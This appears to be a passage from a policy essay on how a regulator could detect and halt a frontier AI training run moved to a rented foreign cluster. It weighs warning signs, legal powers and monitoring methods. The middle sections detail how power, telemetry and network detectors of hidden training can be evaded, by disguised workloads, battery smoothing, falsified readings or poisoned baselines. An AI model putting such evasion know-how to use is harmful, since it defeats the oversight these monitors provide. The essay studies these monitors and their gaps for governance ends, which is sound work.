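| Reservation for a later date | At least 5 months | No duty to report | Cloud company | Weak | Calculated from planned dates |
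| Finished roof | About 5 months | 2 weeks | Satellite analysts | Weak | Assumed |
| Headquarters move, listed company | 3.5 to 7 months | None | Shareholders, SEC | Strong | Observed outside AI |
| License application for chips | 2 to 6.5 months | None | BIS | Weak | Calculated |
| Executives' travel | 1 to 6 months | Days | Flight trackers | Weak | Assumed |
| Working chips removed from home | 1 to 4.5 months | 1 to 3 weeks | Site operator | Strong | Calculated |
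| Job advertisements for cluster engineers | 2 to 4 months | 1 week | Anyone who looks | Medium | Assumed |
| Relocation offers and visas | 1 to 4 months | No duty to report | Staff, host government | Weak | Assumed |
| Enquiry about a finished cluster | 1 to 4 months | No duty to report | Cloud company | Weak | Assumed |
| New chips leave the factory | 26 to 111 days | 14 to 215 days | Server maker | Weak | Calculated |
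| New subsidiary for renting a cluster | 3 weeks to 3.5 months | 1 week if somebody is watching | Host country's register | Weak | Calculated |
| Staff start preparing data and code | At least 2 months | None if one of them reports it | Employees | Strong if they explain the plan | Calculated from one case |
| Core intellectual property transferred | 0 to 3 months | Up to 21 months, or never | Developer's lawyers | Medium | Assumed |
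| Lease of a finished cluster | 1 week to 2 months | About 15 months in the Norwegian case | Cloud company | Weak | Calculated |
| Training tests on a serving cluster | 1 to 2 weeks | Minutes to a day with a suitable meter | Site operator | Medium | Assumed |
| Data or checkpoint sent abroad | 9 hours to 74 days | No duty to report | Developer's security staff, cloud company | Medium | Calculated |

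Only land clearing and headquarters moves have observed lead times.

The three cases below involve a training run of 10^26 operations, a level that most of the models Kaplan described stayed under. The developer trains on 11,900 B300 chips for 96 days, and day 0 is the first day of training. The regulator already has the legal power to act, but needs 30 days to use it after learning the developer's identity and location. The dates are assumptions chosen from the ranges in the table.

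### A new site

In the first case, an American developer commissions a new data center in Johor.

| Day | Event | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| −520 | A local operator applies for power and planning permission | Grid operator, planners |
| −400 | The developer signs the contract and land clearing begins | Operator, lenders, satellite analysts |
| −240 | The operator orders the chips | Chip supplier |
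| −150 | Contractors finish the roof | Satellite analysts |
| −75 | The chips leave the factory | Server maker, customs offices |
| −60 | The chips arrive, and engineers at home start preparing the data | Site operator, employees |
| −1 | The developer sends its data | Its security staff, cloud company |
| 0 | Training begins | Site operator |

The contract sets the usable lead time because it is the first event that connects the developer to the site. Such contracts can become public early, as Anthropic's did in Queensland. If the regulator learns of this contract after 45 days, its order comes on day −325, more than ten months before training. If it learns after 135 days, the order still comes on day −235.

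If nobody reveals the contract, satellite images would show the cleared land by about day −386. The regulator would then have months to ask the operator and each frontier developer who the customer is. This might be slow because Johor has many building sites, but there are few frontier developers to ask.

The margin nearly disappears if the regulator identifies the developer only from the chip shipment. The seller has to report the shipment because the developer is American, under the exclusion Morrison Foerster describes. If BIS used its older half-yearly timetable, the report would arrive 32 to 215 days after the chips left. The order would then come between day −13 and day 170, but the developer would have a finished model by day 96. There would be no such report for a site in Norway.

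### A finished cluster

In the second case, the developer leases a working cluster through a new Singapore subsidiary.

| Day | Event | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| −75 | The developer asks several cloud companies about clusters | Their sales staff |
| −60 | Engineers at home start preparing data and code | Employees |
| −50 | The developer registers the subsidiary | Anyone watching the register |
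| −30 | The subsidiary signs the lease and gets access | Cloud company |
| −14 | Engineers test the cluster with made-up data | Cloud company |
| −2 | The developer sends its data | Its security staff, cloud company |
| 0 | Training begins | Cloud company |

Suppose the cloud company had to report the lease and its real customer within 15 days. The regulator would learn of it on day −15 and issue an order on day 15, when the developer would have done about 16% of the training. If the report came a quarter late, the order would come on day 105, nine days after the run had finished.

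No such duty exists, so a regulator today would more likely miss the lease. The developer set up the subsidiary 20 days earlier, which could in theory give better warning. An official who found it within a week could act by day −13. But the register may not show which developer is behind it, and the regulator might learn nothing until the training run is over.

A nearly finished cluster gives the regulator much more time. If the developer signs when the roof is finished, about 150 days before training, the same 15-day reporting duty leads to an order on day −105. Even if the report is three months late, the order still comes 15 days before training.

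### A cluster that already serves customers

In the third case, the developer has rented 20,000 B300s in Norway for a year to run its models for European customers. It decides to train on 11,900 of them.

| Day | Event | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| −60 | Engineers at home start preparing data and code | Employees |
| −14 | The developer directs customers to other data centers | The developer, perhaps the site operator |
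| −10 | Engineers run training tests on the freed chips | Site operator, with a suitable meter |
| −1 | The developer sends its data over the existing line | Its security staff, cloud company |
| 0 | Training begins | Site operator, with a suitable meter |

This case gives a regulator the least warning because the company, the contract and the chips are already in place offshore for ordinary reasons. The developer only has to transfer its data and code and start using the chips for training, all on systems that it or its landlord controls.

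Moving the customers' requests is not much of an obstacle either. Operators already steer requests between regions to manage demand, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on data centers and power grids. A halt order could make this easier by leaving the developer's domestic training cluster idle. Those chips could then serve the European customers while the chips in Norway did the training.

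The training tests determine the usable lead time in this case. If a meter detects them on day −10 and the regulator is told immediately, its order comes on day 20, after 21% of the training. If the report is a quarter late, the order comes on day 110, two weeks after the run ends. Without a meter, the regulator may have nothing to act on until the developer releases the model or someone discloses the training.

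| Case | Sign that sets the usable lead time | Order if reported as assumed | Order if reported a quarter late | If missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New site | Contract | Day −325 | Day −235 | Day −13 to day 170, from chip reports |
| Finished cluster | Lease, with a 15-day reporting duty | Day 15 | Day 105 | Probably after the run |
| Serving cluster | Training tests, with a meter on site | Day 20 | Day 110 | Possibly never |

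A report from an employee could give the regulator much more warning in the second and third cases. If one of the engineers reported the plan on day −60, the order would come on day −30. If that engineer waited three months longer, the order would come on day 60, with 63% of the training done.

### Could power or network use reveal the switch?

Ordinary electricity data would probably not be enough. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review, reports that training draws steadier power than serving from hour to hour. But the difference can be small. In the simulated profiles used by *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026), average power at a serving site was 92% of its peak. A site whose hourly readings became slightly higher and flatter might simply have gained customers.

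A faster meter could pick up a more specific sign of training. In most large training runs, all the chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that follows this rhythm even when its speed changes. From five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of training runs while wrongly flagging 1% of the recordings without a large run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, because detection fell to 33% at one reading a second.

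A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% error rate means about three false alarms a day. To reduce these, Kimpson and colleagues also combined the recordings from a whole day, which cut false alarms to roughly one day in a thousand. The best disguise they tried still failed in 87% of day-long tests, and it nearly doubled the computing that training needed.

All of those results come from simulated power data, and nobody has yet tested the method at a real data center. Some ordinary work, such as processing documents in large batches, may produce a rhythm similar to that of training. Batteries installed to protect the grid could smooth out the training rhythm, and training methods that don't keep the chips synchronized may not produce it.

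Researchers have tested ways to identify a chip's workload from its electrical current, using single chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 to distinguish training from serving and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) compared a chip's current with earlier recordings of its permitted work. The method detected all 188 periods of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

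That false alarm rate would be unmanageable if an inspector monitored every chip separately:

11,900 chips × 24 hours ÷ 8.8 hours ≈ 32,000 false alarms a day

The inspector could instead monitor a sample of chips and respond only when many raised alarms together, because a large run uses all the chips at once. The inspector also needs recordings that contain only permitted work. Kimpson found that if the operator trains a model while the inspector is making these recordings, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign of failure. Someone also has to attach the probes, which in Norway would require the host government's help or the landlord's consent.

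The landlord may not need probes. Nvidia's chips already measure their own power use, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) identified training from nine such readings with 98.2% accuracy, though only 43% to 87% for the disguised work that was hardest to identify. A cloud company could collect these readings from chips it rents out, so this is probably the most practical method for the third case. It is less useful if the developer owns the site or controls the software on the rented machines, because the developer could then falsify the readings.

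Network traffic inside the cluster is another clue. During training, healthy chips send data either at full speed or not at all, and the operator's switches can record this pattern (*NVIDIA Spectrum-X*, 2026). Serving a request, by contrast, involves only a few racks for seconds to minutes (*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, 2026). The site's connection to the outside world is less informative. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device to record fingerprints of everything entering and leaving a data center, but they note that it would not directly prevent hidden work inside.

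Even a reliable detector might not show whether a training run will exceed a legal limit. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how much hidden computing a chip's total energy use could rule out. In the worst case, the hidden work could exceed the most the chip could do in its declared number format, because the hidden work might use a faster format that takes less energy.

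Companies could also keep records of how they use their chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log chip-hours by purpose, and think thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total, a developer with 500,000 H100-equivalents could hide a cluster of 30,000 within that margin. Separate figures for each foreign site would make such a cluster harder to hide.

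None of this technology is ready for routine use. In 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that power sensors and network monitors still had unsolved technical problems, while whistleblower programs and interviews needed no new technology. The 2026 experiments made progress on the sensors, but faster detection adds little warning, because the order comes about 30 days later whether a meter identifies training in three seconds or a day.

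### Which assumptions matter most?

Construction time is the best-documented figure, but it affects the length of the warning least. If the Johor site took only eight months to build, the fastest time observed for a large site on bare land, the order would still come about 168 days before training.

The regulator's response time matters much more. If the regulator could act in 10 days instead of 30, its order would come five days before training in the second case and on the first day of training in the third. The time between lease and training matters nearly as much, and it could be from one week to two months.

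The size of the run determines how much training an order can still prevent. backslashN quotes Anthropic's statement that many of its models used "considerably less" than 10^26 operations. A run of 3×10^25 operations would take 29 days on the same cluster, so an order on day 20 would come after 69% of the training. A run of 10^25 would take less than ten days, finishing before the order in both the second and third cases. Using more chips would also shorten a run.

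The third case also assumes that a cluster built for serving has a network fast enough for training. It may not, because a handful of racks can be enough to serve a model with a trillion parameters. Scher and Thiergart suggest imposing this limit deliberately, by giving groups of, say, 128 chips fast connections to each other but slow ones to everything else. The slow connections would be enough to send text to users but not to train a large model across groups. A developer at such a site would have to buy and install new network equipment before training, so its supplier and landlord would know about the work in advance, as they would when a developer equips a new site.

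## Could a regulator act within the warning it gets?

The worked cases assumed a regulator needs 30 days to act after learning of a foreign training run. The US government has sometimes moved much faster. Anthropic disabled two of its models for all customers on 12 June 2026, the day the Commerce Department restricted them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. If the government could always act that quickly, and its powers reached every developer that tried to leave, early warning would matter much less.

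### Why leaving may be close to impossible

Redwood Research thinks a frontier company could not leave quietly. It would have to relocate hundreds or thousands of people and a lot of money and equipment, and the news would be as startling as the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. Moving the chips in secret would be even harder, because smugglers often ship a few thousand at a time, while a frontier company would need millions, and those sit in data centers that officials could watch.

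Once officials knew, they could use two sets of powers. Under the Export Administration Regulations, BIS decides which goods, software and technology need a license to leave the country, and it can add to the list without a vote in Congress. Shipping a chip abroad counts as an export even if the shipper still owns it, so BIS could require a license for the move and then deny it. The president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to freeze assets and block dealings with foreign parties, such as leasing a foreign building or selling shares to a foreign fund.

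Willfully breaking either set of rules is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The rules also bind the American banks, cloud companies and shipping firms that the developer would need, so it would have to manage the move nearly alone.

A company that left anyway would soon fall behind. It would leave most of its chips in the United States, and Washington could press chip manufacturers, which depend on American equipment and software, not to replace them. Any international bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would have to turn the company away. The company would also lose its American investors. One reader replying to Redwood Research thought this last point was enough to support the argument by itself, citing venture capital investment of $340 billion in the United States in 2025 and $58 billion in Europe. Redwood Research allows one exception, for a company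 already so far ahead of its rivals that it could withstand these losses.

Leicht reached a similar conclusion in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* in March 2026, from the standpoint of countries that might want to host Anthropic. At the time, Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online at a single American project, while all of Europe's public AI supercomputers together had roughly 57,000 AI chips. A move would also have disrupted Anthropic's plans to list on an American stock exchange before OpenAI.

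### What changes when only one run moves

A developer that wants to finish just one model needs far fewer chips. Europe's 57,000 public chips could not replace a million, but a run of 10^26 operations needs only about 11,900 B300s, equal to a few of the smugglers' usual batches. Renting a cluster abroad requires no chip shipments or mass relocation of staff, so Redwood Research's reasons for thinking that the government would notice a departure mostly do not apply to a rented run.

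Its argument about punishment is much stronger, because a developer that rents compute abroad can still be penalized at home. Whether punishment deters the developer depends on how likely it thinks it is to be caught and how much it expects to gain. A developer that believed one more run would put it far ahead of everyone else might think it fits the exception Redwood Research describes.

The president could also act before any developer planned to move training offshore. An order might forbid all frontier developers to pay for large foreign clusters without a license. Officials would then need warning only to catch violations. But the order would also cover ordinary foreign projects, including Anthropic's campus in Queensland and OpenAI's in Abu Dhabi, and officials would have to decide whether to license each one.

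Readers on the forum LessWrong raised other doubts. One pointed out that model weights did not seem to be under export control, and BIS has since deleted its unenforced control on them. Another noted that the president was going out of his way to allow chip sales to China. The essay's author accepted this as weak evidence of a more permissive government. But he replied that chip sales bring profits to American companies and that Washington can stop them later, while a company that has left is much harder to bring back.

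Another reply suggested that a company could move its headquarters to Europe and keep using American data centers. Leicht doubts this, because Washington could restrict the company's remote access once it became foreign. He would prefer allied democracies to gradually attract a "sizeable minority" of American developers' computing power and business. That might make the industry more resilient, as he hopes, but it would also give more developers a large working cluster abroad, and a regulator gets the least warning when a developer already has one.

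### What the emergency powers allow

IEEPA is quick to invoke, and a prepared White House could complete most of the steps in a day. The president must declare a national emergency over a threat that comes "in whole or substantial part" from outside the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*. He must also consult Congress beforehand where possible, send it a report explaining the threat and the measures, and update it at least every six months.

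Presidents have used emergency powers to restrict American companies' foreign plans before. In 1968 Lyndon Johnson limited direct investment abroad by US companies to protect the country's balance of payments. He relied on an older law and on an emergency that Harry Truman had declared in 1950 over Korea. Congressional reports later criticised this as an abuse, and in 1977 Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which gives presidents narrower powers and requires a new declaration for each new threat. The precedent shows that a president can restrain domestic companies abroad, though Congress has since tried to stop presidents from using an old emergency as a pretext.

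In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA doesn't let the president impose tariffs. The Court also listed what the law does allow, including powers to "prevent or prohibit" imports and exports. Redwood Research relies on this distinction between taxing and banning, since it has outright bans in mind.

A less obvious limit is the exemption for information. In 1988 Congress barred presidents from using IEEPA to stop the import or export of publications, films, photographs, tapes and "other informational materials", according to the text on CustomsMobile, and it widened the exemption in 1994. A developer could argue that the exemption covers training data, which is largely text, images and video. Weights are harder to classify because they are numbers used to run a program, which are little like the materials listed.

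The 1988 exemption did not cover materials that were under certain export controls, and the current version has a similar exception. BIS may therefore have weakened the government's position slightly by deleting its control on weights, though it could write a new one. The Treasury has read the exemption narrowly, according to the encyclopedia article *International Emergency Economic Powers Act*. Even if the exemption covers the files, it probably doesn't cover rent payments for a cluster, so blocking those payments looks legally safer.

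Export law offers a way around the exemption because it rests on a different statute. Mayer Brown notes that BIS could publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category for items that don't yet have a permanent entry on the control list. BIS could put unfinished checkpoints or unpublished training code there. It would have more trouble controlling data that anyone can download, since export rules generally don't cover published information.

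BIS has also begun to claim some control over chips that are already abroad. Morrison Foerster explains that the Remote access rule covers data centers that start serving Chinese companies, even if the chips' current owner had no part in the original export. BIS could presumably write a similar provision for training runs that violate a halt order, but a foreign data center owner might ignore it. The owner's main reason to comply would be its need for future chip shipments.

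Lawsuits could slow any of these measures or leave them in force for months, and a regulator can't know in advance which will happen. Lower courts ruled against Trump's tariffs in 2025 but paused their own decisions, so the tariffs remained in force until the Supreme Court ruled, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The first of those decisions came in May 2025, almost nine months before the Supreme Court's. If courts treated an order against a foreign training run the same way, even an unlawful order could stay in force for longer than two 96-day runs. But in September 2020 a federal judge blocked a ban on new TikTok downloads hours before it was due to start, partly because of the exemption for information.

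### Who gives the halt order?

Redwood Research assumes that the president wants to stop the company. It has good evidence that American leaders want to keep their lead in AI, such as the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. But an administration that wants to keep the lead doesn't necessarily want to stop a training run. If a developer threatened to train abroad, the administration might prefer to withdraw the halt order.

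An order from anyone other than the federal executive would be harder to enforce, because only the executive can use export controls and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). A California court could fine a company or hold its executives in contempt for training in Norway, but it couldn't block payments to the Norwegian landlord or refuse an export license. The federal government might not help, since in December 2025 Trump directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

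Smaller countries have less leverage over a developer that trains abroad. If France ordered Mistral, its best-known AI developer, to stop an offshore training run, it could punish the company at home. But France doesn't control the supply of Nvidia chips and can't threaten to cut foreign banks off from the dollar, so it would need help from the host country, its European partners or the United States. Warning that came early enough to negotiate would therefore matter much more to France than to the United States.

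### How fast have governments acted?

| Action | Counted from | Time until it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Letter restricting Anthropic's models | The letter | Same day |
| Remote access rule | Filing of the rule | 3 days, with 90 more for existing services |
| Remote access rule | Press report of Chinese engineers training in Malaysia | 17 months |
| China's block on the sale of Manus | Announcement of the sale | About 4 months |
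| Limits on American investment in Chinese AI and chips, under IEEPA | Executive order of August 2023 | Nearly 17 months |
| Confirmation that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licenses for chips | Start of a disputed gap in enforcement | About 18 months |

Governments acted within days once they had decided what to do, but deciding took much longer. In the clearest example, the last row, officials may have gone a year and a half without enforcing a license requirement they already had. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials dispute whether the gap existed. The Remote access rule took effect three days after filing, but BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, so several parts of the government had already agreed.

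The June letter was faster because it concerned one company and relied on existing powers. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that the letter followed warnings from Amazon and others that users could get around the models' safeguards. If a regulator could act against a foreign training run in one day instead of 30, its order would come on day −14 rather than day 15 for the finished cluster, and on day −9 rather than day 20 for the cluster that already serves customers. Both orders would then come in time, provided that someone reported the lease or the training tests as assumed.

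However, one day is an optimistic estimate of the response time. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic complied at once, held daily talks with officials, and committed to working with the government on future releases. A developer that had rented a foreign cluster to avoid a halt order would be more likely to go to court and keep training until it lost. The regulator would also have to persuade a foreign landlord or host government to stop the machines, which Commerce didn't need to do in June.

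### Trump's threat to tax foreign data centers

On 20 November 2026, the day after the Remote access rule took effect, Trump said that American companies building data centers abroad would face "a tremendous tax". *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also said his administration would not let a planned data center in Finland go ahead. He was inconsistent about whether this was a ban, saying first that the government wouldn't allow companies to build abroad and then that they could if they paid. *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026) reports that he gave no details of how he would enforce the policy and said he hadn't yet told his own officials.

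No order carrying out the threat seems to have been issued by early December. Anthropic's project in Queensland passed its Australian federal check five days after the press conference. The threat was also hard to reconcile with the Remote access rule, which makes it easier for American companies than for foreign ones to equip data centers in countries such as Malaysia.

Trump would probably need Congress to pass a tax on foreign data centers. The Supreme Court based its tariff ruling partly on the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to tax. It is hard to see how IEEPA could allow a tax on foreign data centers if it doesn't allow one on imports. The president may have a stronger legal basis for banning these projects than for taxing them. He may also look for another statute. Katten's *The Evolving Landscape of Presidential Tariffs After the Supreme Court's Decision* describes how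 quickly he imposed new tariffs under a 1974 trade law after the ruling, but that law covers imports.

A tax on building clusters wouldn't necessarily affect a developer that rents one. It could still make warning signs more useful if it discouraged ordinary foreign projects, because the few that remained would be stronger evidence that a developer had some other reason to go abroad. But a credible threat of the tax might also prompt developers to secure foreign capacity before it began.

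### Ways to learn sooner

The European Union's AI Act already requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 training operations, or of learning that a model will pass that level. A run of 10^26 operations over 96 days passes that level on about day 10. If the two weeks began then, the developer could notify the Commission as late as day 24, and a 30-day response would end on day 54. If the developer knew the size of the run when it signed the lease on day −30, its notice would be due by day −16 and the response would end by day 14.

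Other governments cannot fully rely on the EU's notification duty for warning. It is meant for models that developers put on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a company trains only for its own use. Developers send the notice to the European Commission, which has no general duty to pass it on to the US government.

The United States came close to having a similar system. In September 2024, under President Biden, BIS proposed that American companies report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations, including any they planned for the next six months. They would also have reported their large clusters. Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, and BIS never finished the rule. Even with quarterly reports, a developer that first approached cloud companies the day after filing, and began training 75 days later, would have been training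 for about 16 days when its next report came due.

A waiting period would give the regulator time to act before training starts. Under American merger law, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and normally wait 30 days before completing it. If frontier developers had to give 45 days' notice before starting any training run above 10^25 operations on a foreign cluster, a regulator that needed 30 days to act would have 15 left, however fast the developer could otherwise start. The requirement would have to apply to training runs and not just cluster leases, or it would miss developers that already have foreign clusters.

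A developer that intends to defy a halt order might not file the notice. The duty to file would still help, because failing to file would be an offense before any halt order existed, and prosecutors could prove it without showing why the developer went abroad. Employees would also have a clear violation to report. But a regulator would want a second source that doesn't depend on the developer's honesty.

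Cloud companies are the obvious candidates to warn a regulator. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities, and report within 15 days when one trained a large model that could be useful for malicious hacking. The department never put the rule into force. The proposal covered foreigners using American clouds, so it would have missed an American developer renting directly from a Norwegian company. It might have caught the same developer renting from an American cloud company through a Singapore subsidiary.

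The United States could cover foreign cloud companies by making reporting a condition of buying advanced chips. The Remote access rule already requires data centers to look for Chinese owners behind their customers, and BIS could ask them to look for American frontier developers too. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, a paper comparing nine areas of AI policy, finds strong benefits in handling rules for computing providers internationally. It considers, among other factors, the risk that companies will move to escape national rules.

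Host governments could order a data center's owner to switch off the machines, but they may not want to. According to ProMarket, countries that want to avoid conflict or preserve their autonomy sometimes let companies exploit differences between national rules. Norway, for example, earns money from its data centers and might reasonably ask why it should enforce an American order against an American company.

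The US could promise other countries reliable chip supplies if they agree to report large leases and enforce halt orders. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have made a similar offer, capping chip exports to most countries but allowing more to those that reached an understanding with the US government, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The US could also threaten countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or new license requirements for chips, which are among the consequences the Bureau of Industry and Security lists in the Remote access rule. Either approach takes time to negotiate, so an agreement would have to be in place before a halt order.

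### Cost, secrecy and the fear of driving companies away

The notices themselves would add fairly little work. If six developers each filed ten a year, officials would receive just over one a week. Delay could be more expensive. At the rate calculated earlier, $139 million for 96 days, leaving a cluster idle for 30 days would cost about $43 million. A developer could avoid most of that by filing before its lease began, unless it had found the cluster at short notice.

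Delay also matters because models lose their value quickly. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. He was criticising limits on releases, but the same argument applies to a month's wait before training. The argument is weaker if engineers are still preparing the data during that month. In the Malaysian case, this preparation took more than eight weeks.

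The more serious objection is that a notice could expose a developer's secrets. Officials would learn from it where the developer planned to train, when, and roughly how large its next model would be. Competitors and foreign intelligence services would want that information. Notices could be kept confidential, as American merger filings are, but no law can guarantee that nobody will leak or steal a file. Officials could reduce the damage by asking only for the site, the dates, the number of chips and the name of the real customer.

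Developers might also respond to a notice duty by moving more of their work abroad, or new companies might start there. Redwood Research concedes that American staff can probably leave to join foreign companies, though without their old employers' intellectual property, money and chips. If it is right about those obstacles, existing developers can't credibly threaten to leave over a filing requirement. The risk is harder to dismiss for companies that don't exist yet. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue more broadly in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading, in which case a halt in one country would mostly hand the work to others.

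Such objections have influenced legislators. The most demanding state bills on frontier AI have failed, while more modest ones that mirror existing industry practice have become law, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A duty to give advance notice of foreign training would go beyond current practice. Debating it in Congress could also prompt developers to rush to lease foreign clusters, as a halt law could, unless the duty covered later runs on clusters they had already leased.
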